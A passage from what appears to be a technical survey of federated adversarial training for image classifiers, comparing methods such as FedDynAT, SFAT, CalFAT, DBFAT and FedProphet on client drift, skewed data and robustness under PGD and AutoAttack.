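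The gain on coloured digits is much larger, and that test does involve a shift between training and testing. But the shift is in how often each colour appears with each class, and no attacker perturbs the images. The shared version also scored barely above guessing on its worst group. The split was meant to give every client examples of all four groups, so one shared set of weights should have worked as the adversary. Poor tuning may therefore explain part of the gap.

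### Clients that return with an old δ

The analysis of private perturbations assumes that every client takes part in every round. With 1,000 clients and ten per round, a client takes part about once every 100 rounds. It then receives the current θ but still has a δ_i fitted to a much older model.

Suppose a client has the loss θ²/2 + δ(θ − c) − δ²/2, which is largest at δ = θ − c. If θ has moved by 0.5 since the client's last visit, its stored δ_i is wrong by 0.5, and so is the gradient for θ. Even if θ then stayed fixed, ten ascent steps of size 0.1 would leave 35% of the error, and the gradient would be wrong by about 0.33 on average over those steps. The client could take ascent steps before updating θ, but it would need 22 to remove 90% of the error.

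If the loss is strongly concave in δ, making θ move very little between visits should limit the error, but training then takes many more rounds. If the loss is only concave, slower training doesn't give this protection, because the worst δ can jump even when θ moves only slightly. Yashwanth and colleagues leave the problem open. Liu and colleagues give a guarantee for client-level adversaries under partial participation, but it bounds the primal-dual gap. Deng and colleagues consider that gap meaningless as a measure of convergence when the losses are nonconvex in θ, as they are for neural networks.

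### Rebuilding δ for every batch

Standard PGD training computes a new δ for every batch, so clients store no perturbations that could go stale between rounds, however long they are away. The problem becomes ordinary federated minimisation of Φ with inexact gradients, so client drift and sampling error remain.

Giving each image its own perturbation δ_j also removes most of the sampling noise in the ascent, because the gradient of an image's loss with respect to its δ_j doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. The noise in the theorems above arises when many examples share one adversary variable and a mini-batch includes only some of them.

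In exchange, the client has to do more computation, which is why Reisizadeh and colleagues rejected the approach for phones. If the attack stops at a distance *e* from the worst perturbation, the gradient for θ can also be wrong by up to L*e*, and only a better attack reduces this error, not smaller training steps. In a strongly concave problem with κ = 10, ten ascent steps of size 1/L may leave 35% of the starting distance. On a real network, the attack may also end at a lower peak of the loss, and then more steps from the same start would not help.

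Rebuilding is therefore the natural choice for perturbations of individual images. It is much less practical for a client-wide adversary, such as an affine shift with millions of entries or a noise generator, because fitting one from scratch can take many passes over the client's data.

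## How robust are networks trained this way across clients?

In most experiments on federated adversarial training, each client builds a new perturbation for every image with projected gradient descent (PGD), trains θ on the perturbed images, and sends only θ to the server for averaging. This avoids the problems of a shared δ, but client drift, unequal local work and missing clients remain. The usual threat model, in which the attacker knows the parameters exactly, is realistic in this setting because every participating client receives θ and any of them could be the attacker.

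Unless noted otherwise, results on CIFAR-10 are for ℓ∞ perturbations with r = 8/255.

### The first measurements

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) first studied this question in *FAT*. They divided three datasets equally among 51 clients, all of which took part in every round, and perturbed half of the images in each batch. They then measured robust accuracy under a PGD attack.

| Dataset and radius | Clean, one machine | Clean, federated | Robust, one machine | Robust, federated |
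|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.15% | 99.09% | 92.76% | 90.92% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.15 | 89.33% | 88.67% | 80.35% | 69.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.20% | 70.29% | 38.58% | 35.59% |

On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the clients sent an update after every batch, so taking several local steps between updates cannot explain the 11-point drop on FashionMNIST. One possible cause is that each client used Adam, which scales each parameter's step by that client's own recent gradients. Averaging the clients' steps is therefore not the same as taking one step on the average gradient.

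Zizzo and colleagues also trained on FE-MNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, spread over 3,500 users. The server drew three clients per round for 2,500 rounds, so the average client took part about twice. Training failed to converge when clients perturbed half or all of their images. It converged when they perturbed 10% of the images for the first 200 rounds and 80% after that. The resulting network had 72.3% clean and 33.7% robust accuracy, compared with 82.1% and 37.2% for a network trained on one machine. Training on one machine had also needed to start with fewer perturbed images, so federated averaging was not the only source of the instability.

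Shah and colleagues separated the effect of dividing the data from that of skewing it. They used five clients, each of which made one pass over its data per round. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD.

| Network and data | One machine | Clients with well-mixed data | Clients with skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | 75%, 42% | 74.5%, 42% | 67%, 36% |
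| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | 75%, 44% | 75%, 44% | 68.5%, 36% |
| Small convolutional network, EMNIST characters | 84.5%, 72% | 84%, 72% | 84%, 58% |

Dividing well-mixed data among clients lowered robust accuracy by almost nothing, while skewed data lowered it by 6 to 14 points. Shah and colleagues conclude that skew hurts adversarial training more than ordinary training, but their clean accuracies only partly support this. Skew lowered clean accuracy by 8.5, 4 and 4 points in ordinary training, and by 7.5, 6.5 and 0 points in adversarial training.

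Stronger skew lowers accuracy much more. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, divided each class of CIFAR-10 among five clients using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1. Federated PGD training reached 47.0% clean accuracy and 26.7% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 75.9% and 42.2% on well-mixed data.

### Why perturbed images can pull clients further apart

An attack makes every image harder to classify, and harder images produce larger gradients for θ. Suppose the linear classifier from earlier has θ = (2, −1) and r = 0.25, and one client has the example a = (1, 0.5) and another has a = (0.5, −0.5), both with b = 1. Both margins are 1.5, and the clients' gradients for θ differ by a vector of length 0.204. The worst perturbation lowers both margins to 0.75, where the logistic loss is steeper. The difference between the gradients then grows by 76%, to 0.359, although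 the clients' data have not changed.

That comparison holds θ fixed. During a round, the local models also diverge, so each client attacks a different network. Shah and colleagues suggest that a client's perturbed images become increasingly specific to its own data and model. To check for drift, they compared the internal representations of two clients' networks after rounds of 50 local passes. The representations were generally less similar after adversarial training than after ordinary training, especially in the layers near the output.

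Local models can specialise very quickly. Chen and colleagues started five clients from one well-trained network and let each make a single adversarial pass over its own skewed data. With the best of the existing methods they tested, the local models classified only 15% to 29% of clean test images correctly. One of them recognised 97% of the images in one class and none in six others. The researchers did not compare this with ordinary training, so it is unclear how much of the specialisation the perturbations cause.

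Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, varied the training radius instead. Drift, measured as the distance between a client's parameters and the average, grew with *r* on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy ended 6.3 points below its peak with r = 2/255, 11.2 points below with 4/255 and 13.1 points below with 8/255. This decline is weaker evidence than the drift, because robust overfitting produces a similar decline on a single machine.

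### Making fewer local passes as training goes on

Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training on skewed CIFAR-10 data took about 800 rounds to converge with one local pass per round, compared with 300 for ordinary training. With five or 20 passes, robust accuracy came close to the same level much sooner but then fell as training continued, as the drift example with two quadratics would suggest.

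Their method, FedDynAT, therefore starts with many local passes and reduces the number at regular intervals. One schedule began at 50 and halved it every five rounds. FedDynAT also uses a penalty from an earlier method, FedCurv. The penalty keeps each local model close to the other clients' previous models, most strongly in the parameters that mattered most to those clients.

The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD for five clients with skewed CIFAR-10 data.

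| Local passes | Penalty | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | 67.1%, 27.8% | 64.9%, 35.0% |
| Fixed | Yes | 66.6%, 31.0% | 65.8%, 35.2% |
| Decreasing | No | 66.5%, 34.8% | 66.8%, 35.0% |
| Decreasing (FedDynAT) | Yes | 66.6%, 35.3% | 66.8%, 35.9% |

Most of the gain comes from the schedule, and the gain is large only when there are few rounds. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the fixed schedules, because Shah and colleagues reported results for those schedules at the number of passes that gave the best *clean* accuracy. At 50 rounds that number was 20, which tends to increase drift.

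The penalty doubles the upload per round, because clients send a measure of importance for every parameter as well as the parameter itself. The decreasing schedule without the penalty therefore uploads about as much in 100 rounds as FedDynAT does in 50, and the accuracies are almost identical (66.8% and 35.0%, compared with 66.6% and 35.3%). The schedule still reduces communication, since FedDynAT needed only 100 rounds to come within a percentage point of what training with one pass per round reached in 800.

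### Giving more weight to clients with low loss

Zhu and colleagues' method, SFAT, keeps local training the same but changes how the server averages the clients' models. Each client reports its loss on perturbed images, and the server gives extra weight to the clients with the lowest losses. With five clients on CIFAR-10, the one with the lowest loss gets 1.4 times the weight of each of the others, which raises its share of the average from 20% to 26%. The aim is to reduce the influence of local models that a strong attack has pulled far from the rest.

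The clients had skewed data and made ten local passes in each of 100 rounds. SFAT raised clean accuracy from 58.1% to 63.4% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 32.6% to 37.1%. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose less, from 29.2% to 31.7%. The AutoAttack gain was 2.3 points on SVHN and only 0.2 on CIFAR-100.

SFAT gives more weight to the clients with the lowest losses, the opposite of worst-case weighting. When Zhu and colleagues gave the client with the lowest loss 0.6 times the weight of the others, accuracy under PGD fell to 24.4%. Worst-case weights may still be right for someone who cares most about the worst-off client, but they appear to make this kind of training less stable.

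By design, SFAT also introduces the mismatch between intended and effective client weights that normalised averaging removes. The mismatch is small, with χ² = 0.018, compared with 0.225 in the example of two clients with unequal work. The favoured client changes from round to round, so some of the bias should average out.

It is less clear that SFAT works by reducing drift. The table lists each method's measured drift on CIFAR-10 after 100 rounds, alongside its accuracy. FedProx pulls each local model towards its starting point.

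| Method | Drift | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 23.5 | 32.6% |
| SFAT | 21.9 | 37.2% |
| FedProx | 12.6 | 33.8% |
| FedProx with SFAT | 10.8 | 36.8% |

FedProx nearly halved the drift but added only about a point of robust accuracy, while SFAT reduced drift by 7% and added more than four points. Zhu and colleagues reply that they are concerned with the extra drift that attacks cause, not the total drift. However, SFAT also helped when the data were well mixed, raising accuracy under PGD from 37.4% to 42.8%, a larger gain than on skewed data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that clients with well-mixed data overfit in different directions. If so, SFAT may work partly by reducing robust overfitting, and it would be worth comparing it with keeping the parameters from the best round.

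### Correcting for missing classes

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the mix of classes in each client's data. Suppose that 90% of a client's images show cats and 10% show dogs. For an image that could be either, ordinary training teaches the local model to give "cat" a probability of 0.9. A client with the opposite mix learns to give "cat" a probability of 0.1, and the server then averages two networks that disagree.

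Their method, CalFAT, adds the logarithm of each class's local share to the network's scores during training. If s(θ; a + δ) is the list of scores and π_i the list of class shares on client *i*, the loss is

−ln softmax_b( s(θ; a + δ) + ln π_i )

where softmax turns scores into probabilities and the subscript selects the correct class. In the example, equal scores for cat and dog now give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the first client and 0.1 and 0.9 on the second. Both clients can therefore learn the same scores. For a class that a client lacks, a tiny constant takes the place of the zero share. The class then gets almost no probability during local training, so training hardly changes its score, and the client forgets less of what others have learned. The argument assumes that images of a given class look alike on every client.

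The experiments had five clients, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, one local pass per round and 150 rounds.

| Dataset | Clean, PGD training | Clean, CalFAT | AutoAttack, PGD training | AutoAttack, CalFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.96% | 64.69% | 22.47% | 22.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.96% | 44.57% | 10.87% | 11.49% |
| SVHN | 19.55% | 84.15% | 13.64% | 32.57% |
| ImageNet, 12 classes | 30.87% | 49.89% | 11.34% | 12.30% |

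Clean accuracy improved greatly, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose by less than a point on every dataset except SVHN. The SVHN baseline hardly works as a classifier. Its clean accuracy is about the share of test images that show the most common digit, which suggests that the network predicted that digit for most images. The best of the other methods reached 58.4% clean accuracy and 31.6% under AutoAttack, only a point below CalFAT.

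Even the small gain on CIFAR-10 is uncertain, because the paper reports conflicting AutoAttack results for CalFAT at other levels of skew. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, one table lists 25.66% and another 20.35%, although the clean and PGD accuracies in the two tables agree. The higher figure beats every competitor, but the lower one is below the 21.28% for plain PGD training. There is strong evidence that CalFAT protects clean accuracy, but not that it improves resistance to strong attacks.

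### Weighting images and following the global model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, tested conditions closer to those of phones, with 100 clients and a server that drew ten of them per round. Their method, DBFAT, changes the local loss by giving more weight to images near the decision boundary and penalising differences between the local model's output on a perturbed image and the global model's output on the clean one. The global model has learned from all clients, so the penalty should keep local models from specialising too far.

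To judge how near an image is to the boundary, the client counts the PGD steps d_j needed to change the network's answer. The weight of image *j* is

1 − d_j / (d_1 + … + d_M)

for a batch of M images. This formula makes very little difference in a batch of normal size. If half of 50 images need two steps and half need ten, the weights are 0.993 and 0.967. Yet in the ablation on CIFAR-10, removing the weights lowered clean accuracy from 52.2% to 48.4% and average accuracy under four attacks from 27.8% to 25.9%. Removing the penalty, which changes the loss much more, cost only about one point of each. Either the code uses a stronger weighting than the printed formula or chance variation between runs explains part of the effect.

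On skewed CIFAR-10 data, DBFAT reached 52.2% clean accuracy and 21.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best competitor was AVMixup, a form of adversarial training with softened labels, at 48.2% and 19.4%. Plain PGD training reached only 15.3% and 8.6% in the same table, but another table in the paper lists 46.8% clean accuracy for PGD training with plain averaging on skewed data. The two tables may use different splits, but AVMixup is still a safer baseline than PGD training for measuring DBFAT's benefit.

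### Devices that cannot afford adversarial training

Multi-step attacks need more computation than many devices can handle. A one-step attack needs the least. *SAFE* (2026) uses one-step attacks for brain-computer interfaces, where clients train on perturbations of their own recordings and the server averages the parameters. The server could check for catastrophic overfitting during training if it had a few suitable examples to attack.

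Another option is for only the stronger devices to train adversarially. *Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposed FedRBN, which passes robustness from these clients to others that can run only ordinary training. Chen and colleagues tested FedRBN on CIFAR-10 and measured 47.8% clean accuracy and 21.3% under AutoAttack, slightly less robust than plain PGD training. But their experiment was designed for a few clients with powerful hardware, so it is weak evidence of how well FedRBN works when some clients can't train adversarially.

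Memory can be a tighter limit than computation. In *FedProphet*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy a client loses by training a network that fits in its memory. The figures below show clean and robust accuracy under different test conditions from those above, so they are comparable only with each other.

| Network | Memory | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1× | 66.57%, 54.33% | 25.64%, 13.49% |
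| Large | 5× | 79.74%, 56.76% | 46.56%, 19.76% |
| Large, each client training a part | 1× | 67.14%, 54.13% | 30.18%, 11.78% |

The large network's main advantage on CIFAR-10 is clean accuracy. Nearly all of that advantage disappears when each client trains only part of the network, because the parts are robust on their own but the combined network differs from each of them. Clients could instead train the whole network by moving pieces of it between memory and disk, but these transfers can take most of the training time, and each attack step adds more.

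FedProphet instead divides the network into consecutive modules that fit in memory. Clients train the first module with a temporary output layer and freeze it once it has converged. They then train the second module on the first module's output, and continue the same way through the remaining modules. From the second module onwards, the attack perturbs the previous module's output instead of pixels.

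For the whole network to be robust, each module has to limit how far an attack can move its output *z*. FedProphet adds (μ/2)‖z‖² to the module's loss, which makes the loss strongly convex in *z*. Suppose that no allowed perturbation raises this loss by more than *c*, and let *g* be the length of its gradient with respect to *z*. If the attack moves *z* by a distance D, strong convexity makes the loss rise by at least (μ/2)D² − gD. This rise cannot exceed *c*, so

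D ≤ g/μ + √(g²/μ² + 2c/μ)

The next module then has to withstand perturbations of at most this size. The bound is reliable only if the value of *c* is accurate, and in practice *c* comes from an attack that may have missed the worst perturbation. The bound therefore justifies the design but does not certify that the trained network is robust.

Training each module for its own temporary output can still be worse than training it for the network's final output. Tang and colleagues show that the gradients for these two outputs are closer when the losses are smooth and robust. Their server also adjusts the perturbation size during training and lets clients with spare capacity train later modules early. They report almost the same clean and robust accuracy as training the whole network at once, with 80% less memory and up to 10.8 times the speed.

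### How much the evaluations establish

A weak test attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. When Zizzo and colleagues repeated their FE-MNIST tests with 100 attack steps and 40 random starts, robust accuracy fell by 10–20%, more than they had expected. For both SFAT and CalFAT, the lead over PGD training was much smaller under AutoAttack than under the PGD attack. Shah and colleagues used the same ten-step attack for training and testing, so their networks' accuracy under the worst perturbation is probably lower than reported.

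Malicious clients can make the problem worse. Zizzo and colleagues had some clients train with defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner had broken, and send the results to a server that used Krum, which replaces the average with the single update closest to its neighbours. On MNIST, robust accuracy was 82.0% under the server's PGD test but only 0.29% under an attack adapted to distillation. Malicious clients used a different form of sabotage against a server that averaged only values near the median. This lowered robust accuracy from 92.8% to 46.2% but clean accuracy only from 99.0% to 94.0%, so monitoring clean accuracy alone would have revealed only a small part of the damage.

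Most of the tests used five clients, and results with more clients conflict. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, models trained with PGD had 22.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with five clients and 10.8% with 100. They conjecture that training converges less easily with more clients. A simpler explanation is that the models with more clients were trained too little. The experiments kept to one local pass per round and apparently 150 rounds as the number of clients grew, while each client's average share fell from 10,000 images to 500, so at a fixed batch size each client took a twentieth as many steps. Zhu and colleagues found no such decline between ten and 50 clients, with accuracy under PGD attack staying between 31% and 33%.

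Their largest test used CelebA, a set of face photographs, divided among 455 clients. SFAT raised clean accuracy from 57.6% to 58.5% and accuracy under PGD from 22.2% to 24.1%. The benchmark task is to tell whether a person is smiling, so both networks were only slightly better than guessing even without an attack.

Training across clients does not have to reduce robustness much. On CIFAR-10 data that was well mixed across clients, Zhu and colleagues measured 34.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with five clients and 34.5% on one machine. Both are far below the top RobustBench accuracy of 75%, mainly because the top entries use much larger networks and extra training images. It is unknown how skewed data across clients would affect networks of that size.

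Comparisons at equal communication are also rare. SFAT adds only one number to each upload and CalFAT adds nothing, so it is fair to compare them over equal numbers of rounds. Control variates double the upload, and the tables that include them do not adjust for this. Most papers also do not equalise computation, even though methods such as TRADES and DBFAT process extra images or run a second network at every step.

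### Which predictions of the theory these experiments test

The drift bounds predict that more local work speeds up early progress but eventually does harm, and Shah and colleagues observed this. Zhang and colleagues also found that five local passes converged faster than two or 20. But Zhu and colleagues gained only 0.6 points under PGD by reducing the number of passes from ten to one, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting.

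Partial participation had a small effect in the one experiment that varied the number of participating clients and used a separate perturbation for each image. Zhu and colleagues divided SVHN among 20 clients and let 4, 8, 12, 16 or all 20 take part in each round. With plain averaging, accuracy under PGD was 69.6%, 70.0%, 70.3%, 70.2% and 70.3%. The sampling factor (n − P)/((n − 1)P) falls from 0.21 to 0.08 between the first two settings and is close to zero for the rest. Accuracy roughly follows that pattern, but its range is only 0.7 points, about the same as the variation between runs reported for some of their other SVHN results. Sharma and colleagues saw a clearer effect on CIFAR-10, but with one perturbation shared by all images.

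The results on unequal local work do not support the theory. In most of the FedNova paper's experiments with ordinary training, normalising the clients' updates added several points of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues combined FedNova with PGD training and found that it changed clean and robust accuracy by at most half a point each. Zhu and colleagues made the amounts of data held by ten SVHN clients more unequal, which should increase the bias of plain averaging, but accuracy under PGD rose from 70.7% to 72.1%. Giving large clients too much weight may do little harm on a pooled test set when those clients hold most of the data.

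Control variates behaved more as the theory suggests. Zhu and colleagues found that control variates raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.2% to 31.0% on CIFAR-10 with five clients, and from 12.2% to 15.3% on CIFAR-100 with 20 clients. With skewed data and ten of 100 clients per round, Zhang and colleagues found that control variates lowered clean accuracy from 46.8% to 42.4% and barely changed robustness. On CelebA, with 455 clients, training with control variates failed to converge. Stored corrections become outdated when clients miss many rounds, which could explain the worse results with 100 and 455 clients. However, Chen and colleagues found that control variates lowered accuracy under AutoAttack even with five clients that never missed a round.

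Much of the minimax theory is irrelevant to these tests because clients rebuild δ for every batch. None of the experiments estimates κ or measures the gradient of Φ, so they cannot confirm a convergence rate. They also do not vary participation and the number of local steps τ together, so they do not show whether sampling error grows with τ. No experiment compares τ local steps with one step on a batch τ times as large.
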